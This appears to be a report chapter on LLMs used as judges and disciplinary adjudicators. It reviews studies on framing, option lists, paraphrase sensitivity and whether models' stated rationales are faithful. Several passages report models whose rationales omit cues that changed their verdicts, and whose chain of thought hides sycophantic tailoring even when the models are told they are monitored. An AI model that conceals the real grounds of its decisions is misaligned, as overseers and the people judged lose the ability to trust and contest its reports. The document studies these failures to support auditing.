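### GPT and federal judges on the same appeal

The best evidence that LLMs follow rules more steadily than people comes from giving both the same case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, using the design of an earlier experiment on 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. A judge who cared only about the law would respond to the precedent and ignore how sympathetic the defendant was.

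GPT-4o did roughly that, as had students in the same experiment. The federal judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, without success, and they call the model a "formalist judge". An instruction did work on seven of Chun and Elkins's models, but it dictated a result, while Posner and Saran were asking for a different manner of judging.

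In a later comparison on a technical question of jurisdiction, GPT made no errors whether the law was a firm rule or a looser standard, but judges made errors even under the firm rule.

If these results hold more widely, an LLM adjudicator would help an unlikeable person with a sound case. The evidence from the war crimes appeal is thin, however, because it comes from one case and, if each judge saw one version, only about eight judges saw each. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes the defendant's character as influencing the judges "at the margins".

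### The same odds as a gain or a loss

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat equivalent descriptions of a probability alike, such as a 60% chance that a treatment works and a 40% chance that it doesn't. They wrote 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal claims, each with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success, and asked seven models to answer yes, no or uncertain to whether the person should go ahead.

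Mentioning the loss instead of the gain changed the answer in 32.4% of comparisons. The most common change was from "uncertain" to "no", followed by "yes" to "uncertain". Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often (63%), compared with 33% for GPT-5 and 22% for Qwen3-VL. Chance explains only a small part of these changes. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeating the same wording changed 7% of answers, while switching between gain and loss changed 34%.

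The models were giving advice here, mostly on questions with no single right answer, so the results don't show how they would apply a rule. But LLM adjudicators also receive probabilities. A university could tell one either that its plagiarism detector is right 80% of the time or that it is wrong 20% of the time. In a disciplinary system, an answer of "uncertain" might mean that a person reviews the case. If so, wording that turns "uncertain" into a firm answer would also remove that review.

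Zhang, Cui and colleagues reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of chance variation, by simply stating both probabilities in the prompt. Telling the models to look past the wording helped less, reducing the share only to 22.8%.

### A middle option changes the dose

The list of permitted answers can matter as much as the question. In *Beyond Binary Audits*, Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard (2026) asked four models whether to prescribe hydrocodone, an opioid painkiller, to patients recovering from surgery. If the answer was yes, the model chose between a one-week and a four-week supply. An expert had marked one week as correct for every patient. The researchers then added two options, a two-week supply and "none of the above", and changed nothing else.

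| Model | Correct dose, two options | Correct dose, four options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 0% |

Accuracy fell by 21 points on average. When the prompt included extracts from medical guidelines, the average fall was 14 points, but GPT-4o-mini lost 40 points and Llama lost 26, while the other two models improved slightly. In a larger test with more detailed patient histories, the researchers changed the middle option from two weeks to three, and models chose it 7 points less often on average. The meaning of the middle option therefore affected their choices to some extent, as well as its being in the middle. The options always appeared in the same order and each prompt ran only once, so position and chance may account for part of the effect.

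Psychologists have found a similar pull towards the middle option in people, which they call the compromise effect. If the pull in models also applies to punishments, the list of available sanctions could change the outcome of a disciplinary case. This is an inference, because Roy and colleagues tested only prescriptions. Suppose a manager asks a model to choose between a warning and dismissal, and it chooses a warning. Adding a two-week suspension to the list might lead the model to choose suspension for the same conduct. Adding "refer to the police" as the harshest option might make dismissal look moderate.

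The pull toward a middle option could also help the accused. GPT-4o-mini mostly got the dose wrong when it had two options and often chose the middle one when it had four, so the added options probably lowered some of its answers from four weeks. Similarly, an employee facing dismissal might benefit if suspension were also an option. A firm can prevent much of this by setting the list of sanctions before it knows whose case it is, and by having the model decide whether there was a breach before it sees that list.

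### Rephrasing a question about a contract

Many policy disputes concern whether a word covers some conduct. American judges face the same problem with statutes and contracts, and they often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand the word. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the issue was whether "landscaping" included installing an in-ground trampoline. In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked ChatGPT, and its answer was that the word could include this. He argued that models can help show how people ordinarily use words because they are trained on so much everyday writing.

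In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested that argument on 138 short insurance disputes. They asked 15 models about each dispute in nine ways, such as "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?", whether John is *not* covered, and whether the model agrees or disagrees that he is covered. A consistent model would reach the same conclusion every time, but this happened in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

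That result makes the models look worse than it should. One form of the question was whether the model disagreed that John was not covered, a wording that confuses people too. Most of the models were small, and several had no training in following instructions. The researchers chose them because Newsom's argument was about what models learn from reading text. Three gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

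GPT-4, the strongest model tested, reached the same conclusion in at least seven of the nine forms for 125 disputes, but in all nine for only five. Even without the four forms that caused most of the trouble, answers were unanimous only a third of the time. Newer models would probably handle the double negatives better.

The researchers also compared the models with about 1,300 people who had judged the same disputes. At its best, GPT-4 predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, while always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. In one dispute, an artist filled her bathtub with paint and the tub cracked. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of the people did.

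According to Purushothama and colleagues, Jonathan Choi's *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) tested paraphrases on a much larger scale, with 2,000 for each of five questions, and found considerable sensitivity across different models, training methods and ways of reading the output. They warn that this invites "prompt shopping", in which someone keeps rewording a question until the model gives the answer they want.

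Even the tone of a question can change the answer. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, put Newsom's two questions to GPT-3.5 a thousand times. The answer to whether the trampoline was landscaping was yes in 12.4% of runs, no in 7.8%, and not firm either way in the rest. When they instead opened with "whats landscaping mean?" and made the second question slightly more casual, yes answers fell to 6.6% and no answers rose to 42.4%.

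They found a similar effect with a prenuptial agreement that could be read as ending at either of two divorce filings. Two versions of GPT-4 committed to the second filing 18% and 24% of the time when Jennie filed and Mark was paying. When the names were swapped, they did so 49% and 47% of the time. The names were as irrelevant as the hardship stories in Chun and Elkins's test, but this contract was ambiguous, with no equivalent of the credit score that settled the answer there.

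### Why fluent text is not yet interpretation

A model's reasons may be convincing even when its answer depends on the wording. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, had Claude decide 37 US Supreme Court cases. It agreed with the Court in 27, and he wrote that he often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that he can't use the Court's decisions to validate Claude while preferring Claude when the two disagree. He would need some other standard of good judging, and evidence that Claude meets it.

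They also object to treating persuasive writing as proof of sound reasoning. A convincing judicial opinion used to be good evidence that its author had worked through the problem. Now that an LLM can write one for either side, readers can no longer learn much from the text about how anyone reached the decision.

Courts get their authority partly from how they decide. Grimmelmann and colleagues imagine a judge who lets a pet octopus pick the winner of a case and then writes an impeccable opinion. Once people learned about the octopus, the ruling would lose its authority, however good its arguments were. A mathematical proof, by contrast, is valid wherever the idea came from.

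Grimmelmann and colleagues mostly tested models that are now old, so their evidence of unreliability is dated. Their argument about process doesn't depend on the model's quality, and it also applies to pretext. A manager who has already chosen whom to dismiss is in the same position as the judge with the octopus, even if the rationale is excellent. Grimmelmann and colleagues suggest that experimental validation and adversarial testing could eventually justify giving LLM output some weight.

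A model's rulings could stay the same under every rewording and still mask a real disagreement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model for a word's ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer, and that most critics question only whether the model can supply it. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 LLMs graded the same 15 Thai bar exam answers. Where the grading rules were silent on a point, the examiners split two to one between coherent readings, but 22 of the LLMs graded in or near the majority's range. Someone who consulted only the models would see near-unanimity and might never learn that a qualified examiner had defended another reading.

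### Which changes matter, and who controls them

The studies measure different things, so their numbers can't be ranked against each other. Instead, the table lists each change with the person who usually controls it.

| What changes | Result | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant emotional story | Approvals changed by 0.1 points | The person being judged |
| The same odds as a gain or a loss | 32% of answers changed, but under 1% reversed | Whoever presents the evidence |
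| The form of the question | GPT-4 was fully consistent on 5 of 138 disputes | The operator |
| The set of options | Correct doses fell by 21 points on average | The operator |
| A direct instruction | Approvals rose by 51 points | The operator |

One possible explanation is that questions, options and instructions define a model's task, while a story is only background. Developers train models to follow instructions, so changing the task would have more effect than changing the background. Chun and Elkins suggest something similar but haven't tested the mechanism.

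The clarity of the rule probably matters as well. Researchers mostly tested stories on cases with a numerical threshold, and rewording on questions that were open to argument. A credit score of 672 is below 680 however the question is worded, so I expect a good model would get the mortgage case right in most of the nine forms that Purushothama and colleagues used. None of these studies varied both the clarity of the rule and the kind of change, so we don't know how much of the models' resistance to stories would remain under a rule against "disrespect".

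The last column of the table is the worrying one for selective enforcement. A human official who can be swayed by a story is less consistent, but the accused has some chance of influencing the decision. The accused mostly loses that chance with an LLM adjudicator.

### One message under three questions

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an employee called Dana writes in a team channel, "Another plan from people who have never met a customer." The firm's Rule 14 forbids demeaning colleagues but allows criticism of their work. The firm runs the same model 20 times on each of three questions.

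| Question | Replies | Runs that find a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "Does this message break rule 14 or comply with it?" | 9 break, 11 comply | 9 |
| Accusing: "Did Dana break rule 14 with this message?" | 15 yes, 5 no | 15 |
| Exculpating: "Did Dana comply with rule 14 in this message?" | 14 yes, 6 no | 6 |

The model's rationale would probably look reasonable under either question, because the message is ambiguous. It might answer the accusing question by writing that the message belittles the planners by implying that they don't know their jobs, and the exculpating one by writing that the message criticises a plan and names nobody. A manager who had asked only the accusing question could report that 15 of 20 runs found a breach, and further reruns would seem to confirm it.

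Asking both ways exposes the problem because the accusing and exculpating questions are exact opposites. If the wording had no effect, the two shares of "yes" would add up to 100%. Here they add up to 145%:

framing gap = share of "yes" to breach + share of "yes" to compliance − 100% = 75% + 70% − 100% = 45 points

A positive gap means the model tends to agree with whatever it is asked, and a negative gap means it tends to say no. The run-to-run variation that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found will produce some gap by chance, but with 20 independent runs of each question, that gap would rarely exceed about 30 points.

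This comparison only works if the two questions are true opposites. "Was Dana contemptuous?" and "Was Dana making a fair point?" aren't opposites, because she could have been contemptuous while making a fair point. Asking whether she complied is also better than asking whether she did *not* break the rule, because some models misread negatives, and the gap would partly reflect those misreadings. Fox never asked ChatGPT the opposite of his question about DEI, so the humanities grants case doesn't allow this comparison.

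An accusing question may also affect some groups more than others. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, gave eight small models short scenarios that didn't say which of two people had done something, so the right answer was "unknown". Questions phrased in a harmful way produced about twice as much stereotyped bias on average as neutral or positive ones. On a second test, with open-ended replies, positive wording produced more harmful responses, so an auditor can't assume that positive wording is safer. When the researchers had the models consider the opposite wording and revise their answers, the gap between wordings on the first test shrank by 92%.

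A firm that finds a large gap in Dana's case should treat the verdict as unclear and give the file to someone who has seen neither rationale. It could also use the neutral question from the start, because stating both possibilities is close to what worked for gains and losses. It would then need to swap the order of "break" and "comply" in half the runs, in case the order affects the verdict.

The paired test can't detect every way an operator might bias the ruling. If the prompt also tells the model to find a breach regardless, a model that follows the instruction will say that Dana broke the rule in 100% of runs under one question and that she complied in 0% under the other. The shares add up to 100%, so the gap is zero. Leaving out the sentence that allows criticism of colleagues' work could also make the model find more breaches under both questions, with little or no gap. To catch either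 change, an auditor has to read the whole prompt and compare it with the firm's actual policy.

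## Whether the stated reason is the real reason

Suppose an auditor has read the whole prompt in Dana's case and found nothing wrong with it. The prompt quotes the full rule and asks a neutral question, and the model's rationale is that her message belittles the planners. The auditor still can't tell whether the model found a breach for that reason or, for example, because the file gives Dana's job title as "contractor".

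A rationale is plausible if it convinces a reader who knows the rule and the file. It is stable if the model gives the same reason every time it judges the file. It is faithful if it names the factors that produced the verdict. If a model judges contractors more harshly because they are contractors, but always cites their tone, its rationales can be plausible and stable without being faithful.

Researchers use an experiment to test whether a rationale is faithful, because reading it isn't enough to tell. They change one cue that shouldn't matter, such as the job title, and keep everything else the same. If the verdict changes, they check whether the rationale gives the cue as a reason.

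| | Rationale cites the job title | Rationale doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes | Faithful about an improper reason | Unfaithful: it omits something that mattered |
| Verdict stays the same | Probably unfaithful: it cites something that made no difference | No sign of a problem with this cue |

One pair of runs proves little, because verdicts also change by chance. The test also covers only the cues that someone thinks to change.

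### Cues that move verdicts and go unmentioned

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) had six older models pick the better of two texts, with made-up labels dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025. Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's choices between answers to factual questions by 30 percentage points towards whichever text carried the recent date, and none of its rationales mentioned dates. On creative writing, the swap shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and its rationales didn't mention dates either.

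Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the dates more often, in 46% and 57% of their rationales on factual questions, yet the labels still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. A model's rationales can therefore disclose a bias that still affects its choices.

Those percentages cover all the rationales, including ones where the date changed nothing. *CRoS* (2026), which tests hints planted in questions, counts only the cases where a model switched from a right answer to the wrong one the hint suggested. It then measures how often the model credits the hint in its reasoning.

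In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues looked for influences that models left unmentioned when making decisions about people. Seven models decided whom to interview for a job, whom to lend to and whom to admit to university. Another model suggested facts that might matter and wrote two versions of each file. A fact counted as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions significantly and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Most of the effects were between two and six percentage points. Every gender and race effect that met this test favoured women or minority applicants.

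In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. In two files with the same finances, it described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the files where its decision changed.

That last figure probably makes the model's explanations look less honest than they were. The published significance level implies that the decision changed in about 350 of the 2,500 files, roughly 220 in favour of the minority applicant and 130 against. If the 130 were due to chance, a similar number of the 220 probably were too, which leaves about 90 decisions that religion changed. The model cited religion in about 45 files, so it may have disclosed religion's influence in up to half of those 90. But an auditor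 who read only the rejected file would have seen a sensible explanation based on debt.

One weakness of the method is that a rewritten file may differ in more than the intended fact, and the researchers discarded 42% of the suggested facts for that reason. But when they secretly told a model to favour something and hide the preference, the method detected 85% of the biases. An organisation could run the same check on its own adjudicator before using it to judge anyone.

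### Hints that change the answers of reasoning models

Much of the earlier work concerned chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews this work. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that irrelevant features of a prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, swayed models' answers even though the models' reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

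Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. The average was only 53.9% for hints that played on sycophancy. A manager's opinion in the prompt would be a hint of that kind.

A model's reasoning can also reveal influences that its answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. These counts rely on keywords, and a mention of the hint doesn't always disclose that the model followed it. Even so, someone who appeals against a verdict should ask for the model's reasoning, if the operator has it, as well as the stated rationale.

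How the cue reaches the model matters too. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open models, including some of the largest released in 2026. They asked the models for views on matters such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included cues about the user's own leanings. Each cue appeared either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool had fetched. Some cues summarized the user's leanings plainly, while others were emails or browsing history from which the model had to infer them.

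When an answer followed the user's leanings, all 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor it if they learned the leanings through a tool or had to infer them than if the user's message stated them. The gap between the message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it.

Those were opinion questions, so the result may not carry over to rulings. But an LLM judge that searches an employee's file may find emails that show which outcome the manager wants. The evidence suggests that the judge's reasoning would be less likely to mention the influence of those emails than the influence of an open request in the prompt.

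*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier research that offers some reassurance, finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. A model that has to work through a hard calculation can't easily leave out the steps that matter. Deciding whether one message is rude takes much less reasoning, so the finding is less reassuring for many conduct cases.

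### Five ways of labelling the same texts

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) uses a fuller set of label changes. Five small models compared two summaries of the same document. In most tests, an LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. The labels credited one to an LLM and the other to older software that copies sentences from the document.

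| Condition | What the judging model sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| True | The labels that the researchers treat as correct |
| Flipped | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | Credible badges that carry no information |
| Revealed afterwards | Flipped labels, then the true ones after the verdict |

With an ordinary prompt, which asked for a verdict and a short explanation, the models almost never declared a tie, even without labels. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts when they saw the true labels after the flipped ones. The verdicts therefore seem to depend strongly on the labels, though some of the reversals may come from being asked twice, since none of the five conditions repeated the question with the labels unchanged.

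The researchers' main measure is the share of all movement from the blind verdicts that went towards the side the label favours. It ignores the amount of movement, so a model that changed one verdict in a hundred could score the same as one that changed fifty. With true labels and the ordinary prompt, all five models scored the maximum of 1.00. With flipped labels the score was about zero, which would be odd if the models simply preferred one label.

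The padding results are easier to interpret because they include effect sizes. Under the ordinary prompt, padding one summary with redundant text shifted 4% to 11% of outcomes in its favour. Between 30% and 55% of the explanations used language that fitted the padding, for example by treating length as a sign of detail.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that labels led the models to rewrite their explanations heavily even when the verdict stayed the same. Scores for the difference between explanations ranged from 0.75 to 0.81, where 0 means identical. These scores seem too high for two explanations of the same summaries, because even unrelated texts should score about 0.5 by their formula. The figures may be on another scale, such as the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount.

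### Evidence before the verdict

The proposed remedy is to make the model state its evidence before any preference. The model first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and supports every note with a quotation. The notes are then locked, and the model scores the summaries from them alone. The scores determine the verdict.

With this method, the models declared ties on 82% to 94% of the near-identical pairs. They changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts after the true labels appeared, and padding shifted at most 2% of outcomes. Simply telling the models to consider the same four criteria before deciding made the padding problem worse, with shifts of 9% to 14%. Perhaps a checklist without locked evidence gives a model more criteria under which to credit padding.

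Some of the improvement is built into the method. If scores can come only from locked notes, a label that appears later cannot affect them. A label shown while the model writes the notes could still influence which quotations it selects, so hiding the label altogether is safer. The tests covered only summarisation, and the paper gives no confidence intervals or results from repeated random seeds.

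Evidence from human judges also supports giving reasons before the decision. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) found that judges in China who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by a biasing stimulus than those who decided straight away. A forced period of deliberation had a similar effect, so the benefit may come from slowing down more than from writing. When someone else wrote the reasons, as law clerks often do, the bias grew stronger.

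A court in Shenzhen has adopted a procedure much like the last one. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, report that the judge decides first, a model then writes reasoning to support the decision, and the judge revises it. The model can produce good reasons this way, but they can't have led the judge to the initial decision.

Majumdar and colleagues also collected explanations after the verdicts. An operator could instead have the model first quote everything in Dana's file that counts for or against a breach, along with the rule and its exceptions. The operator would then ask for the verdict in a fresh prompt containing only those quotations. This would keep Dana's job title out of the final step, though the title could still affect which quotations the model picked.

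### Steady verdicts with changing reasons

A stable verdict doesn't mean the reasons behind it are stable. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested this at Workday, which makes human resources software. Four models checked whether AI-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions. Each model judged 320 texts 90 times at its most repeatable setting. On average, more than 99% of the verdicts on a given question agreed.

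Shergadwala measured reasoning stability as the share of the 90 justifications that gave the most common reason. Stability averaged only 19% for a rule that limited reviews to 200 words. The models answered "yes" or "no" consistently but cited different word counts. Stability was 99% for a rule that required a specific phrase, because the model could quote the phrase. It ranged from 35% to 83% on subjective questions, such as whether a career statement felt action-oriented.

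The low figures have several possible explanations. A model can miscount a text of about 120 words as 118 or 123 and still be right that it is under the limit. On the subjective questions, a model might cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next, and both could be fair examples of action-oriented language. The grouping was also strict enough to separate 155 from 156, so it may have split some paraphrases of a single reason.

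A wrong count is still a serious fault in a disciplinary notice. If one run of a model counts 14 late arrivals and another counts 11, the employee has good reason to doubt both. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can check, which would remove many such errors with almost no extra work.

A model's overall verdict can also differ from what its scores on individual criteria would predict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four models compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall score. If the overall score follows from the five criterion scores, a formula should be able to use them to predict it. For GPT-4o-mini, the formula left 26% of the variation in overall scores unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it left 71% unexplained when the model reasoned first and up to 90%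 when it didn't.

These models are old, and the experiment used a single benchmark. The instructions also told the judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject. A single formula with fixed weights can't account for this, so it would count some legitimate judgment as unexplained. Still, this check is unusually easy to copy because it needs only the operator's records. If a firm's adjudicator scores each message for hostility, target and context, an auditor can test, without rerunning the model, whether those scores predict its findings.

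### A true reason that leaves out the others

A rationale may also give one real ground for a decision and omit others. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies this in a setting where the real grounds are known, because fixed rules make the decision and an LLM only explains it. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. The model Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be refused because of the home.

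When a rulebook contains many independent prohibitions, an applicant refused for several reasons would usually still be refused after fixing any one of them. This was true in at least 95% of such cases in six of the seven rule systems tested. Across 20 models, 37% of the explanations that fully named a true reason left out others that would still have led to refusal. The leading commercial models did much better. When several reasons applied, they named enough of them for the applicant to avoid refusal in 92% to 99% of cases. Asking the weaker models for every rule that applied improved their explanations.

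If a disciplinary decision doesn't list every breach the enforcer has found, the enforcer can cite the others later. An employee is better protected if the firm has to state all its grounds at the start and can't add to them.

### A second model as reviewer

Another model could check the first one's verdict and rationale, but *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this obvious safeguard works well. The researchers showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. They then added a plausible explanation of the answer and changed nothing else.

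Without an explanation, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers. A plain justification lowered that rate by 12.7 percentage points, a step-by-step rationale by 13.8, and arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques by 12.5. Empty text that looked like an explanation had no such effect, so the models seem to have responded to specific support for the answer.

The share of correct answers that the models rejected also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6% with plain justifications. So the explanations mostly made the models more likely to accept any answer, without clearly changing how well they told right from wrong. Suppose a reviewer with these rates checks 1,000 findings of misconduct, 100 of which are wrong.

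| What the reviewer sees | Wrong findings caught | Correct findings overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The finding alone | 42 of 100 | 210 of 900 |
| The finding with a plain justification | 30 of 100 | 113 of 900 |

The reviewer makes fewer mistakes overall when it sees the justification, 183 instead of 268, but 12 more people would be left with a false finding. An operator who looks only at accuracy would conclude that showing the justification helps.

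The task differs from reviewing misconduct in ways that could matter. The models judged answers to questions about medical scans, charts and other images. Each question had a known answer, and many were hard for the models. On a separate set of easy questions, persuasive explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers by less, from 84% to 77%. Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. A reviewer of a conduct case can reread the message and the rule, which are both text, but vague rules give it no clear answer to rely on.

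Cai and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the models to decide conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter, and having them answer the question themselves first increased it by 13%. The effects varied a good deal between models.

For an adjudicator, it is probably best to give the second model the file and the policy without the first model's verdict or rationale, then compare the results. The operator should also hide the job title and similar cues, since both models may react to the same cue. In Arcuschin and colleagues' tests, hidden gender effects ran in the same direction in models from several companies, so agreement between two models doesn't rule out a shared bias.

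The question a reviewer is asked matters as well. Arunkumar V found that LLM judges passed nearly every explanation when asked only whether its reasons were correct. A strong judge spotted the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would change the outcome. A reviewer of Dana's case could be asked whether the message would still breach the cited rule if a director had written it.

### People rationalise too

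Human judges also give reasons that omit what influenced their decisions. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports that the rate at which federal judges in the war crimes experiment upheld the lower court's ruling differed by 45% between the two defendants. Their written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) found that Chinese judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify decisions influenced by irrelevant facts.

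Human officials' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones, which is a fair answer to anyone who would reject LLM adjudicators and trust what officials write. But a model is much easier to test. An auditor can give it the same file a hundred times with one fact changed, whereas a human judge would remember the case after the first time. An organisation therefore has less excuse for relying on a model's rationales without testing them. A hidden preference in one model also affects every file it judges, while a firm's managers have different prejudices from one another.

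Another reply is that a legal reason can be valid whatever prompted it. The mortgage applicant's credit score of 672 was below the lender's minimum, so refusing the loan is correct even if the model reacted to the applicant's name. The Supreme Court took a similar view of traffic stops in *Whren*. This reply works when anyone can check the facts, the rule settles the outcome, and everyone in the same position gets the same result.

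Checking that the stated reason is valid isn't enough when the rule leaves room for choice. Claude Sonnet 4's paragraph about debt could justify a refusal, but the model approved another file with the same debt ratio, so the ratio can't explain why it refused one applicant. The check also fails when the complaint is about unequal treatment, because a valid reason for refusing one person with a score of 672 doesn't explain why another with the same score got the loan. In some cases, the legality of a decision depends on the real reason for it. McMahon treated ChatGPT's DEI rationales as evidence of unconstitutional discrimination, whether or not the labels were accurate.

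A valid reason also doesn't help people decide what to change if it isn't the real reason. Dana could soften her tone for a year and still be found in breach if the model was reacting to the word "contractor". Her employer might notice that contractors are disciplined more often than other staff and read their files to find out why. It would find repeated complaints about tone and might send the contractors on a course in polite writing, which wouldn't address the cause.

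## Chatbots in decisions to discipline and dismiss employees

Dana's firm at least gave its model a written rule and a fixed question. A manager with a ChatGPT account can skip both, paste in an employee's messages and ask for grounds to dismiss that employee. Managers consult chatbots about their staff, but it is much less clear how many use chatbots this way.

### What managers report

Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* is based on an online survey of 1,342 US managers that the careers website commissioned in June 2025. About 65% of the managers used AI at work, and 94% of those, or roughly 61% of everyone surveyed, used it for decisions about the people who reported to them. The survey also found that 77% used AI to determine promotions and 64% to determine dismissals. These percentages appear to refer only to the managers who used AI for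 decisions about their reports, in which case they amount to 47% and 39% of all the managers. The "half" in the title is therefore about right for promotions but too high for dismissals.

Just over a fifth of the managers who used AI this way let it make decisions without human input often or all the time. Nearly all of them said they would step in if they disagreed with a recommendation, so some probably interpreted "without human input" loosely. Most relied on general chatbots, and ChatGPT was the first choice of 53%. Twenty-four percent had received no training in using AI ethically to manage people.

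These numbers are weak evidence about misconduct cases. The published results include no question about whether managers asked a chatbot to judge misconduct or search for breaches of a staff handbook. A manager who asked ChatGPT how much notice to give could truthfully report using AI for a dismissal. The survey also excluded managers without a degree or with a household income below $75,000. *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), written by employment lawyers for Law and the Workplace, introduces the findings with "If a recent survey is to be believed", and that caution seems right.

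In a few tribunal cases, employers used AI to write dismissals, which is different from using it to judge employees. In an Australian case described in Mondaq's *Dismissed by ChatGPT*, the owner of a small business blamed ChatGPT for an email telling an employee that her job was redundant, and claimed that it did not necessarily convey what he meant. The commissioner ruled the dismissal unfair because the owner had not consulted the employee first. In another Australian case, reported by HR Leader, an employer argued that a legal assistant had abandoned his job, but its AI-drafted text message to him had clearly ended his employment.

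### Two legal tests of a dismissal

Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason that the law does not forbid. An employee who legally challenges a dismissal therefore usually has to show a forbidden reason, such as race, sex or retaliation for a complaint about discrimination. Employers seldom admit to one, so courts often use three steps from the 1973 Supreme Court case *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*. LexBlog's *McDonnell Douglas and the Convincing Mosaic* (2025) sets them out: the employee presents an initial case of discrimination or retaliation, the employer offers a legitimate reason, and the employee then has to show that this reason is a pretext.

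American judges disagree about how to use these steps before trial, when the only question is whether the case should go to a jury. In a dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hittle v. City of Stockton*, Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the steps were designed for trials before a judge. They are worded as requiring an employee to prove pretext, but before trial she needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in her favour. The Court declined another challenge to the steps in January 2026, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026), and the lower courts still differ.

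British law gives employees more grounds to challenge a dismissal, because an employer needs a fair reason even if it has no forbidden motive. For misconduct, employment tribunals apply the test from the *Burchell* case, which requires the employer to have genuinely believed, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation, that the employee was guilty. In *Mr J Caird v British Telecommunications Plc*, the Employment Tribunal also listed as issues whether dismissal was within the range of reasonable responses and whether the procedure was fair. From January 1, 2027, employees will qualify for this protection after six months instead of two years, and the cap on compensation will end, according to *Workplace Investigations* (2026) by the law firm Clifford Chance.

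### A search that begins with a complaint

Suppose Ruth, who works in customer support, complains to HR on March 3 that her manager gives men the better shifts. On March 10 the manager uploads the staff handbook and six months of her messages to a chatbot and types, "Find every rule Ruth has broken." The chatbot lists several late starts, a sarcastic remark, and a chat app message in which she sent a colleague a customer's phone number, which the data protection rule forbids. She did break that rule, and the manager dismisses her for it on March 24.

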